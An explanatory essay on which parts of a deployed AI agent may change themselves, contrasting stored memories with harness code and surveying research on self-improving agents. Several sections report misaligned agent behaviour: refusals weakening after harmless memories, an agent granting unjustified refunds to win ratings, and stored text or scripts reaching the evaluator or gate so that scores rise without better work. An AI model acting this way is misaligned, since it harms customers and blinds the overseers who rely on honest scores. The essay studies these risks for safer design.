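# Which parts of itself should a deployed AI agent be allowed to change: its memories, or also the code that uses them?

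## What a deployed agent consists of and how it can change itself

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by repeatedly calling a language model, carrying out the actions specified in the model's output and feeding the results into the next call. Companies use agents to write software, prepare insurance approvals and answer customers. A deployed agent may run for months, building up a record of its actions and their results. Some agents can use this record to change themselves. The more restricted ones can edit only their stored notes, while others can also rewrite the code that files those notes, selects which ones the model reads and controls the rest of the work.

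Engineers usually divide an agent into the language model and the harness, also called a scaffold, which is all the software around the model: prompts, memory code, tools, control flow and permissions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, credits the formula "agent = model + harness" to a series of articles that Trivedy wrote for the software company LangChain in early 2026. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model by itself only completes text and keeps nothing from one call to the next, and it becomes an agent only once a harness gives it memory and tools. A better harness can therefore improve an agent's performance without a change of model, as *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) points out.

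### One request to a support agent

Suppose an online shop for household appliances has used a customer-support agent for five months. A customer asks whether she can still return the coffee machine she bought three weeks ago. The shop used to accept returns for thirty days, but two months ago it cut the period for kitchen appliances to fourteen days.

The harness first builds the prompt, the text that the model will read. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark with a documented harness, the standing part of the prompt has six components: the agent's identity, its persistent memory, guidance for each tool, facts about the computer it runs on, rules of behaviour, and skills (saved know-how for particular kinds of work). One of the shop's rules forbids refunds above 200 euros without a member of staff.

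The next part is retrieval, the selection of stored memories for the task at hand. The shop's memory store holds several thousand notes, too many to show the model at once, so the retrieval code picks the five whose wording most resembles the customer's question. One of the five gives customers thirty days to return any item. A newer note gives the fourteen-day rule, but its wording is closer to a policy document than to a customer's email, so it ranks ninth and the code does not show it to the model.

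The harness now calls the model, which outputs a request to look up the order. The harness checks that the agent has permission, runs the lookup, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. A second round creates a return label. In the third, the model writes a friendly reply saying yes, which ends the loop because the model has given an answer instead of requesting another tool. (If the conversation had grown too long, the harness would have condensed it.) Many harnesses also contain a verifier, which *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) describes as a component that checks whether the agent accomplished the task instead of relying on the model's claim that it did. The shop's verifier confirms that a return label exists, so the ticket closes as a success.

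The harness logs every step. A week later, the warehouse refuses the parcel, an employee writes an apology, and a new line in the log reads "return rejected, outside the permitted period."

Each night the shop runs a scheduled job called consolidation, which merges, summarises or deletes stored memories. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a commercial version called "dreaming" in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). It reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the memories. The customer chooses whether the changes take effect automatically or wait for a person to review them. The shop's nightly job might connect the rejected parcel with the outdated note and delete the note. It might also merge the two notes on returns and keep the wrong number.

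### What outlasts the ticket

Once the ticket closes, the harness discards most of what the agent was working with: the conversation, the intermediate plan, the tool results. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, separate this short-lived state from the agent's configuration, which they write as

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ).

θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and Σ for the scaffold, including prompts, memory with its retrieval and update policies, tools and control logic. Only a change to θ or Σ affects the next ticket. The log also remains, but it has no effect until a person or a program reads it and uses it to change θ or Σ.

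An agent with a fixed configuration therefore repeats its mistakes. When the next customer asks about a three-week-old toaster, the retrieval code picks the same outdated note and the model gives the same wrong answer. This continues until an engineer reads the complaints, finds the cause, and tests and ships a fix.

This arrangement was normal in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of these systems, 79% relied on handwritten prompts and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Teams often chose this deliberately, giving up some capability for control. The figures are a year old, and the researchers caution against reading them as fixed rates, but they show how much of the repair work people did.

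Waiting for a better model is a poor substitute for changing the rest of the agent. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running alongside new ones, because their prompts and harnesses relied on the old model's behaviour and an upgrade could break them. In a survey of 27 AI product companies for *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents in production, 63% reported low confidence that model updates improved their products, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task.

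### The self-improvement loop

A self-improving agent does part of this engineering by repeatedly proposing changes to itself, testing them and keeping some. This process has five steps, each with its own component.

| Step | Component | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Proposer | A model reads the log of rejected returns and suggests that retrieval should favour newer notes |
| Run | Test runner | A copy of the agent with this change answers 200 old tickets, cut off from real customers and real money |
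| Score | Evaluator | A script compares each answer with what the shop's staff finally decided |
| Decide | Gate | A rule keeps the change if more answers are right and no answer that used to be right is now wrong |
| Carry forward | Version store | The changed agent handles tomorrow's tickets, and its logs feed the next proposal |

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, compress the same cycle into three functions:

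Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ))).

P takes the current system and generates a candidate. F assesses the candidate, possibly by running it, and returns it with feedback. R takes the current system, the candidate and the feedback, and determines which system enters the next round. The proposer can be the agent itself or a separate model that reads the agent's records, and both designs are common.

The gate strongly affects which improvements can build up over several rounds. Zhou and colleagues imagine a research agent whose web searches keep failing. The agent finds that its logs omit the search parameters, so it edits the logging code to record them. The searches still fail, but in the new logs the agent finds a date format that the search tool does not accept, and it fixes the dates in the next round. A gate that accepts only edits that raise the task score would have rejected the logging edit, and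 the agent would not have gone on to fix the dates. At least one real system, Ecdysis, uses such a gate.

Many agents update themselves without first testing whether the change improves performance. A-MEM, which turns interactions into linked notes, and ACE, which maintains a written playbook of strategies, both put their updates straight into memory. Automatic consolidation can work the same way, with a program proposing new memories that the agent uses the next morning. Skipping the test is more common among methods that don't edit code. In Zhou and colleagues' catalogue, 11 of the 49 methods that change neither harness code nor model weights have no acceptance check, compared with 3 of the 43 that edit harness code.

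### Three things an agent can change

The proposer in the table suggested a change to the retrieval code. It could have aimed elsewhere. For the coffee-machine error there are three candidate repairs:

- Delete the thirty-day note. This changes stored content.
- Rewrite the retrieval code so that a newer note outranks an older one on the same subject. This changes the harness.
- Train the model further on corrected conversations about returns. This changes the model's weights.

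Revising a single reply before sending it does not count as any of these. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) count polishing the output of one task as improving the agent only if something reusable changes with it.

The discussion below covers stored content and the harness. Weights raise separate questions, and many companies that deploy agents have little control over them. In 17 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the agent ran on another company's closed model. According to Ren and colleagues, changes outside the weights are also usually faster and easier to undo, while retraining costs more and affects the model's behaviour as a whole.

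Most surveys count an agent's memories as part of the harness, since both sit outside the model. Here, "harness" means only the software, and "stored content" means what the software holds. This distinction lets us ask whether an agent that may edit one should also be free to edit the other. Some items are hard to classify, such as a saved skill with a script attached, so the next section gives the exact test for telling a content-level change from a mechanism-level one.

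The loop can also change the components that run it. Liu and colleagues use the word "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In most systems, people build the improver and it stays fixed. Many researchers speak of recursive self-improvement when the agent's edits extend to the improver. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines the term by whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. Usage is loose, though, and Zhou and colleagues require only that a system modify itself, keep the changes and use the updated version for later tasks and modifications.

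### From proofs to tests

The idea of machines that rewrite themselves is older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could modify its own problem-solving rules, but, as Ren and colleagues recount, it depended heavily on its user to remove the unproductive ones. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that doesn't need a person to do this. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own code and its utility function (typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its life), and a subprogram that searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so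 a rewrite that passes is the best one available, relative to the machine's axioms and resources. The machine must therefore ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful, and nobody could write out such a proof for a shop's retrieval code and the customers who will test it. Recent systems use tests instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program, runs each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions for further editing. Testing made self-rewriting practical, but it also means that a change is only as trustworthy as the tasks, the evaluator and the gate that let it through.

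### How common such systems have become

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) was, by its own account, the first systematic survey of its subject. At least six more surveys of self-improving AI appeared between July and November 2026. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) has the largest collection, with 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. In the subset it uses to measure growth, the number of papers rose from fewer than ten per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. These numbers overstate the amount of work on agents that edit themselves, because the search favoured recent papers and the collection includes work on training models and on automated judges. Of the papers collected, 393 concern systems that improve during deployment, and some of those systems only improve individual answers.

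The catalogue by Zhou and colleagues is narrower and probably a better guide. It lists 107 methods by which AI systems improve themselves. Of these, 89 leave the model's weights unchanged and 43 edit harness code. Researchers now commonly let an agent rewrite its own software, but the number of methods is only weak evidence of how many companies let their deployed agents do so.

It also doesn't show how well the loops work. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. Evidence on that last point is thin partly because few researchers collect it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, reviewed 90 studies that describe their systems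 as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure, but only four of the 26 had compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point and with the same budget.

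## Telling content from mechanism

The shop's agent gave a wrong answer because its memory held an outdated note and because its retrieval code kept picking that note. A company that wants to let the agent repair one of these and not the other needs a definition that also covers edits nobody has thought of yet. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *MemEvolve*, write an agent's memory as a state M, which a procedure Ω updates:

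M(t+1) = Ω(M(t), ε).

M(t) is everything the agent has stored at time t. ε is a piece of new experience, from one action and its result to the record of a whole task. In a traditional memory system, M keeps changing while Ω stays as its designers wrote it. A content-level change is one that the existing Ω makes to M. A mechanism-level change replaces Ω itself, so the same memories and experience now lead to a different result.

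A change is therefore to content if the existing procedures could have made it in response to some experience. Deleting the thirty-day note is a content change, because the nightly consolidation job already deletes notes. Ranking newer notes above older ones is a mechanism change, because no ticket would make the current retrieval code do that.

Zhang and colleagues split Ω into four operations. In the table, e is an encoded experience, s is the current state of the task, Q is the query, and c is the material the model receives.

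| Operation | Formula | In the shop | A mechanism-level change to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | e = E(ε) | A model condenses the log of the refused parcel into a short note | Also record which policy note the agent relied on |
| Store | M(t+1) = U(M(t), e) | The code adds the note to the database | Mark older notes on the same subject as superseded |
| Retrieve | c = R(M, s, Q) | The code picks the five notes closest in wording to the customer's question | Rank newer notes above older ones |
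| Manage | M′ = G(M) | The nightly job merges and deletes notes | Never merge two notes that give different numbers |

Seven of the twelve published memory systems that Zhang and colleagues rebuilt in this form have no manage operation.

Their own system, MemEvolve, changes both M and Ω. It fills memories using several candidate procedures, keeps the best-scoring one and generates variants of it. Each candidate starts every round with an empty memory, so that none benefits from notes gathered earlier. A deployed agent already has memories, so new retrieval code for the shop must work with five months of existing notes. *MemScope* (2026) describes a system closer to this situation, in which a model inspects the agent's logs, stored memories and memory code, then makes small edits to the code in place. The edited code must stay compatible with the existing memory.

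Ω covers only memory. An agent also has procedures for building prompts and routing work, and changes to those count as mechanism-level here too. A configuration change, such as retrieving eight notes instead of five, is a special case. It alters what Ω returns, but only within a range the designers chose, and it doesn't let the agent write a new procedure.

### Content, structure and policy

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM) framework. It distinguishes between memory's content, structure (how the agent organises what it knows) and policy (how the agent decides when to add, update, delete or retrieve something). Content corresponds to M and includes the workflow rules that some agents distil from past tasks.

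The structure of a memory can count as content or as mechanism. A-MEM links related notes by a fixed method, so the links belong to M. ChatDB, which keeps an agent's memory in a database, lets the agent define new tables. By the test above, these tables are still content, because the database software stays the same. But if the shop's agent creates a table of return periods with a "valid from" column, it changes what every later entry can record, and most engineers would call that redesigning the memory.

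Policy mostly corresponds to Ω, but it need not be code. Memory-R1 uses reinforcement learning to train models to choose when to add, update or delete a memory, so part of its Ω is in the weights. In other agents, the model follows a written instruction about what is worth storing, so part of Ω is plain text. "Mechanism" and "code" are therefore not the same category, which matters for several of the cases below.

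*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) sorts the parts of an agent by how hard each is for people to oversee. The five layers are pretraining, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, the agent's description of itself, its memory, and changes to its weights during deployment. Three of the five concern weights, and none covers tool code or control flow. The memory layer combines stored items with the mechanism that selects what to store, which Zhang and colleagues treat separately. But Tallam separates the self-description from other stored text, while the M and Ω notation treats them alike.

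### Six hard cases

Suppose that, after several outdated answers, the consolidation job writes the lesson "ignore records older than a month." The change is content-level because the job wrote the lesson as it writes any note, but the lesson is meant to filter memories, which is the retrieval code's work. It is also a poor filter. The model sees the lesson only if retrieval picks it, and retrieval may not pick it for a question about a coffee machine, because the two have little wording in common. If the shop put the lesson in every prompt, a compliant model would disregard the thirty-day note, but it would also disregard the correct fourteen-day note, which is two months old.

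A skill file with written steps for handling a return is content by the same test, provided that a fixed procedure writes and loads it. Researchers disagree about how to classify such know-how. Lam and colleagues class it as content. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), an early framework that borrows its categories from psychology, has a separate class called procedural memory, which consists of the model's weights and the agent's code. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) applies that term to skills in general. The 2023 paper calls writing to procedural memory "significantly riskier" than storing facts or past events, since it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. The warning fits the skill file under either label, because a wrong step in the file can spoil every return, while a wrong fact about one toaster spoils only answers about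 that toaster.

The skill might come with a script that calculates the last possible return date. The 2023 framework treats new code skills as updates to the agent's code, whereas Zhang and colleagues let memory hold reusable tools. Saving the script doesn't change Ω, so the M and Ω test again counts this as a content change. But if the script can write to the folder that holds the retrieval code, running it can change the mechanism, even when the agent has permission to edit only its memories. A content-only permission therefore works only if stored scripts run in an environment where they cannot modify the harness.

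A retrieval weight poses the opposite difficulty. Generative Agents, a simulation of characters with memories, ranks each memory by recency, importance and relevance. A simple version of such a ranking multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. A higher weight on recency could lift the shop's fourteen-day note from ninth place into the top five without any new code. This is a configuration change, and how mild it is depends on the permitted range. If the weight on relevance were zero, the agent might read the five newest notes regardless of what the customer had asked.

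A single threshold can have equally broad effects. Lam and colleagues adopt a formula that scores a memory by the time Δτ since the agent last retrieved it successfully:

w = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ).

η sets the time scale and κ the shape of the decay, and the system removes or archives memories whose score falls below a threshold. With η at 60 days and κ at 1, a note unused for 60 days scores 0.37. A threshold of 0.3 keeps it, while 0.4 removes it along with every other note unused for as long. In the shop the formula could even favour the wrong note. The agent keeps using the thirty-day note, and the verifier keeps recording success, so the note stays fresh while the unseen fourteen-day note ages out.

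The agent's description of itself is also stored text, for instance a file describing a careful assistant that admits uncertainty. Harnesses that use such a file often load it into every interaction instead of retrieving it only when it seems relevant, so one edit can change the agent's behaviour in all of them. Tallam compares such a file to a constitution, and found in a small experiment that restoring the original text did not fully restore the original behaviour when the agent kept memories from the edited period.

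The system prompt, the standing part of what the model reads, usually mixes content and mechanism. When the harness inserts an updated memory into it, the change is to content. When the agent rewrites the rules of behaviour or the template that arranges the parts, it changes how it builds prompts, which is a change to mechanism even if every word is ordinary English. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* also counts prompt templates as part of the agent's code. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for agents to rewrite their own source code, instead groups prompts with skills and memories as text, and reserves "harness" for the program underneath.

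This disagreement has practical consequences, as the shop's refund limit shows. An agent can remove the 200-euro limit by deleting the rule from its prompt, unless the payment code also checks the amount. With that check in place, the agent might attempt a larger refund, but the code would reject it.

### Can stored text do the work of code?

Several of these cases point to a general objection to drawing the line between content and mechanism at all:

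1. A language model may follow any text it reads.
2. Stored text can therefore do the work of code.
3. A boundary between data and program therefore does not bound the agent's behaviour.

The first premise is hard to deny. Lessons and skill files are useful only because models act on them, and the prompt's format doesn't guarantee that a model will treat a given passage only as information.

A mathematical argument supports the second premise. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected a language model to a memory through a short, fixed loop. The loop takes the next prompt from a set place in memory, fills in any stored values that the prompt refers to, and calls the model. It then scans the output for assignments, such as a new value for a variable, saves them in memory, and starts again. One of the saved values is the next prompt,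 so the text in memory works as a program.

Schuurmans wrote a set of prompts that makes this arrangement imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any algorithm. The machine has only 15 states and two symbols, so the imitation could be verified by checking the model's output for a finite list of prompts. Neither the weights nor the loop changed, so in the notation above, Ω stayed fixed and all the programming was in M.

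One weakness was that pattern-matching code outside the model did some of the computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) showed that a model can simulate the same machine without such code, using 2,027 rewriting rules. So an agent that edits only its stored text could in principle compute anything that an agent rewriting its own code could, given unlimited memory and time.

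*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also provides practical evidence. It rewrote the policies of existing harnesses, such as when to delegate, retry, verify and stop, as documents that a general-purpose agent read and followed while running the task. For one coding harness, 2,900 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) replaced about 60,000 tokens of code and related material. The text version solved 73% of problems on a benchmark of real software bugs, against 67% for the original code. On a benchmark of desktop tasks, text scored 46.3% and code 47.1%. Text replaced code for the harness's decisions, but code still handled the exact operations of executing the tools, running the tests and isolating the agent from the rest of the computer.

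The conclusion goes further than this evidence. In Schuurmans's construction, the model's output can only set values in memory. No program stored there can rewrite the loop, send an email or pay a refund, because the loop has no instruction for it. A fixed harness thus does little to limit what an agent can work out or try, but it can firmly limit what its outputs affect. If a stored note leads the shop's model to request a refund of 500 euros, a check in the payment code will still block it.

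### How far compliance separates text from code

Another argument for the distinction is that code takes effect on every run, while text works only if the model reads it, understands it and complies. Cai and colleagues use this argument to support letting agents edit source code. They add that a model follows any single instruction less reliably as prompts, skills and memories accumulate over weeks of use, and that text cannot fix some faults. For example, a note in memory won't fix a harness that delivers messages to the wrong conversation.

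*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often each model loads at least one stored skill during a task and whether it then follows the skill's guidance, as judged by another model.

| Model | Runs that loaded a skill | Of those, runs that followed it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.7% | 75.7% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.1% | 35.0% | 34% |
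| Qwen3-32B | 25.1% | 14.2% | 4% |

Adherence also fell during a task. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.52 just after loading a skill to 0.13 at the end of the task, while Opus 4.6's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80. This supports part of what Cai and colleagues argue, but Lin and colleagues did not test whether adherence also declines over weeks as text accumulates.

So the reply is right about reliability. An engineer who needs a rule to hold every time should put it in code, and Pan, Zou and colleagues, despite their success with text, advise keeping safety, permissions and evaluation in code in production systems. The reply is much weaker as a safety argument for letting agents edit their memories freely, because a harmful instruction that a model follows in 72% of runs is still dangerous. The gap between the models in the table also suggests that unreliability offers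 less protection as models get better at following instructions, which is what developers want.

Code can also depend on the model's compliance. Pan, Zou and colleagues tested a harness that came from work with Claude Opus 4.6, but ran it with GPT-5.4-mini. The code required the model to call a tool a second time to confirm that it had finished. GPT-5.4-mini often just wrote "DONE" instead, so the code sent it back to work. Of 89 runs, 66 timed out, including 21 in which the agent had already solved the task. The code ran as written every time, but it was built around another model's habits.

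### Three questions that sort the cases better

If text can steer an agent almost as broadly as code can, a company needs to know more than whether an edit changes text or code to decide whether to allow it. Three other questions are more useful.

**Does the change act on one task or on all of them?** A note about one customer's broken kettle matters when that customer writes again, while a self-description or a retrieval weight affects every ticket. A broad change is risky because fixing one failure can break something else, whether the change is to text or to code. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents propose edits to their own operating instructions and had an external gate replay earlier cases before accepting them. Of 383 proposals that the gate rejected on this basis, 211 improved the case that had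 prompted them but made a previously working case worse. These figures cover only rejected edits, so they do not give the share of all edits that cause such regressions. Even a small edit can have a broad effect, since one changed line in the retrieval code runs on every ticket.

**Can people inspect the change and undo it?** Tallam offers a rough score for how much oversight a layer needs:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + 0.05).

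μ is how often the layer changes, c how strongly it affects later behaviour, r how reversible it is and o how easily people can observe it. With Tallam's illustrative values, the self-description scores 0.02 and memory 0.61, although both are stored text. The values are guesses meant to show how the formula works, and one of them looks generous. Tallam rates the self-description as 95% reversible, which is fair for the file but hard to square with the experiment in which restoring the file left much of the changed behaviour in place.

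Changes to code are often easier to inspect and undo than changes to memory. An engineer can read a ten-line change to the retrieval code and restore the previous version. If a nightly job has merged several thousand notes and discarded the originals, nobody can easily see what was lost. Lam and colleagues therefore recommend keeping an unalterable log of raw observations beside the editable memory, so that the system can rebuild what a bad merge destroyed.

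**Can the change reach the evaluator or the gate?** A stored script can reach them if it has permission to write to their files. Plain text can also reach them if they read it. Suppose the shop replaced its scoring script with a model that reads the same memory as the agent. The lesson "a ticket without a complaint was handled correctly" would then raise the agent's score without improving its answers.

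Applied to the six cases, with the system prompt represented by its rules, the questions give these answers:

| Case | Type of change | Tasks affected | Inspecting and undoing it | Route to the evaluator or gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored lesson | Content | Those for which retrieval picks it | Easy to delete, but later notes may repeat it | An evaluator that reads the same memory |
| Skill file | Content | All of one kind | Easy to read and restore | An evaluator that loads the same skills |
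| Stored script | Content | Those in which the agent runs it | Readable, but its effects may be permanent | Permission to write to their files |
| Retrieval weight | Configuration | All | One number to reset | An evaluator that uses the same retrieval |
| Self-description | Content | All | File easy to restore, behaviour less so | An evaluator that loads the same file |
| Rules in the system prompt | Mechanism | All | Easy to read and restore | An evaluator that shares the prompt |

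The stored script counts as content but may be the most dangerous item in the table. The retrieval weight is among the easiest to control, even though it alters Ω. The last column deserves the most attention because a company usually learns from the evaluator's scores that a change has broken other tasks or needs undoing, and a change that can alter those scores can hide both problems.

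## What agents gain and risk when they edit only their memories

A company that is wary of self-modifying agents can compromise by letting an agent change its notes freely but not its code. This is attractive if the notes make the agent better and a bad note can do only limited damage. Agents learn useful things this way, though less reliably than one might expect. Limiting the damage is harder, because in several experiments agents became less safe after storing notes that had nothing wrong with them.

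### Whether memories improve performance

*MemEvolve* compared seven published memory designs with fixed procedures on one agent, Flash-Searcher, a web-research program running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The benchmarks were GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants; xBench, which tests deep web searches; and WebWalkerQA, which asks questions whose answers are several clicks into a website. Scores are percentages of tasks solved.

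| Memory design | GAIA | xBench | WebWalkerQA | Cost per GAIA task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 69.09 | 69 | 71.18 | $0.086 |
| Generative Agents | 66.67 | 70 | 72.35 | $0.061 |
| Voyager | 69.70 | 68 | 73.53 | $0.060 |
| DILU | 66.67 | 69 | 72.94 | $0.059 |
| ExpeL | 66.06 | 64 | 69.41 | $0.059 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 67.27 | 71 | 72.35 | $0.062 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 69.09 | 68 | 71.76 | $0.065 |
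| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 68.48 | 65 | 72.94 | $0.069 |

No design raised all three scores, and ExpeL lowered all three. *MemEvolve* attributes ExpeL's lower scores to its prompts, which suit long research tasks badly because ExpeL was built for household simulations and fairly simple question answering.

Most of the differences, though, amount to only a few tasks. ExpeL solved five fewer of the 100 xBench tasks and three fewer of the 170 in the WebWalkerQA sample. At a success rate of 69% on 100 tasks, chance alone gives a standard error of about 4.6 points. The table is therefore weak evidence that ExpeL does harm or that Voyager's four extra correct answers on WebWalkerQA are a real gain. But it does make a large improvement from any of the seven designs unlikely, at least for this agent. The clearest benefit is a lower cost on GAIA, where all seven cut the cost per task by 20% to 31%, although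 five raised it on WebWalkerQA. *MemEvolve* also presents a competing system, which beat all seven on every benchmark, so there was an incentive to look for weaknesses in fixed designs.

*EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains and losses when it tested 15 memory methods with DeepSeek-V3.2. On 170 WebWalkerQA questions, the model scored 61.2% without memory, and all 13 methods tested on this benchmark did better. Agent Workflow Memory reached 72.4%, almost exactly its score in the table above, but the gain was eleven points here and only one there. The agent in that table, Flash-Searcher with GPT-5-mini, apparently had less to gain from memory.

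The effects were larger on tasks that involve calling software tools. On 50 simulated vehicle-control tasks, a method called ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 36% to 82%. On 50 trading tasks, the playbook method ACE lowered the success rate from 54% to 14%, although neither the model nor its tools had changed. That loss of 20 tasks is too large to put down to luck.

Wang and colleagues conclude that memory helps most on difficult tasks and can hurt on easy ones. In a test with 884 tasks that depend on newly supplied knowledge, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0% on the hardest third without memory and up to 13% with it. On the easiest third it scored 52.1% without memory, more than with any memory method. But the researchers sorted the tasks by DeepSeek-V3.2's own scores without memory. Tasks that the model happened to fail were therefore counted as hard, which favors memory in that group because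 a score of 0% cannot fall. On the easy tasks, the bias is against memory. A plain average over the three levels of difficulty removes most of this bias and gives 21.6% without memory, against 20.0% to 24.8% with it. Seven of the thirteen memory methods score higher than the model does without memory, and six score lower.

The appliance shop would have to measure the benefit itself. Much of its work consists of repeated tool calls, and on that kind of work memory has produced some of its biggest gains, but also ACE's collapse.

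### Less refusal after harmless work

A company can usually see when an agent gets worse at its job, but a loss of caution is harder to notice because ordinary work rarely tests for it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this training still works once an agent starts to learn from experience. The researchers let agents build memories from harmless tasks only and then gave them harmful ones, without changing the models' weights.

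In one set-up, the agents extracted workflows from a fixed set of ordinary tasks (812 for the web agents), and their memory was then frozen. The researchers tested seven models on three safety benchmarks, one of which simulates a household. The share of harmful tasks that the agents carried out rose for every model on every benchmark. It rose by 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, and by about 2 to 7 points on the web tasks of Agent-SafetyBench.

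In another set-up, the agents kept adding memories as they worked. Longer prompts can make models less reliable regardless of content, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a version that replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of BrowserART tasks the agents carried out.

| Model | No memories | Memories | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
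| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra instructions made little difference, so length is probably not the cause. However, the control was not quite neutral, because the added text included clarifications and constraints that may have made the agents more careful. Irrelevant memories would have been a better filler.

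A more likely cause is that the memory is one-sided. It records only tasks that were fine to carry out, so its entries describe how to get things done and not when to stop. The agent then retrieves several of these entries when it gets a request it should refuse. One household request is to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. The memories retrieved with it contain advice to focus on the main goal, find an object before using it, and not worry about unnecessary steps. This advice is sensible but doesn't mention electricity. Retrieving more such entries made the agents less safe.

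Zhao and colleagues had annotators examine the cases in which adding memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved either a general routine or an action that is dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting a flame. In the household tests, though, 18% to 39% of the cases, depending on the model, occurred because the memories had shown the agent the correct output format. Without those memories, the agent had failed at the harmful task for technical reasons, so the memories had made it more capable rather than less cautious.

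One possible remedy is to store refusals as well. In a further test, the agents also worked through 50 harmful tasks, and the researchers controlled what the agents remembered of those tasks. Memories of refusing held down the rate of harmful actions, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) reports a much larger drop in refusals. SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, distilled strategies from three rounds of fixing software bugs. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent therefore still failed to produce what the user wanted for many of the requests it no longer refused.

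Shao and colleagues also let an optimiser rewrite the workflow of a different coding agent, which is a mechanism-level change. That agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The models and starting points differ too much to rank the two risks, but the results do not support the idea that only editing procedures is unsafe. All the models in these safety tests are at least about a year old, so the exact rates probably do not apply to current models.

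### Shortcuts that customers reward

In those tests, the agent still did harm only when a user asked for something harmful. Learning from memory can also make an agent serve ordinary customers badly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that stored its actions and the feedback it received. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly deteriorated. They found in the logs that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

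Ten queries and one model are little evidence, and the timing could easily have been different. But the same thing could happen in the appliance shop. Its log would show a refund and a happy customer, and unless someone also recorded whether the refund was justified, nothing in the log would lead the nightly consolidation job to treat it as a mistake.

The researchers wrote 40 cases by hand to measure how strongly such records influence a model, covering sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a history of actions and feedback, then a new query for which the action with the best record was wrong. The seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made the harmful choice in 71.8% of cases on average with the memories, and in none without them. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers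 designed the histories to mislead, the 71.8% measures how readily models follow a misleading record, not how often an agent's own work produces one.

Telling the models to treat memories as reference material and decide for themselves lowered the average to 51.4%. A similar instruction raised SE-Agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. An agent that may edit only its memories could store such an instruction as another memory, but could not add it to its prompt template.

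### What restoring the old text achieves

Once a company notices that an agent has drifted, it will want to reverse the change. Tallam looked at how far behaviour returns when an agent gets its original self-description back. In the small experiment mentioned earlier, the edited description made the agent more decisive. Users then told it repeatedly that they valued speed and disliked caveats, and the agent decided which of these exchanges to remember. A second model scored its answers to five workplace problems for decisiveness, on a scale from 1 to 7. The score was 2.0 originally, 7.0 with the edit and the memories, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the description but left the memories in place:

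(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

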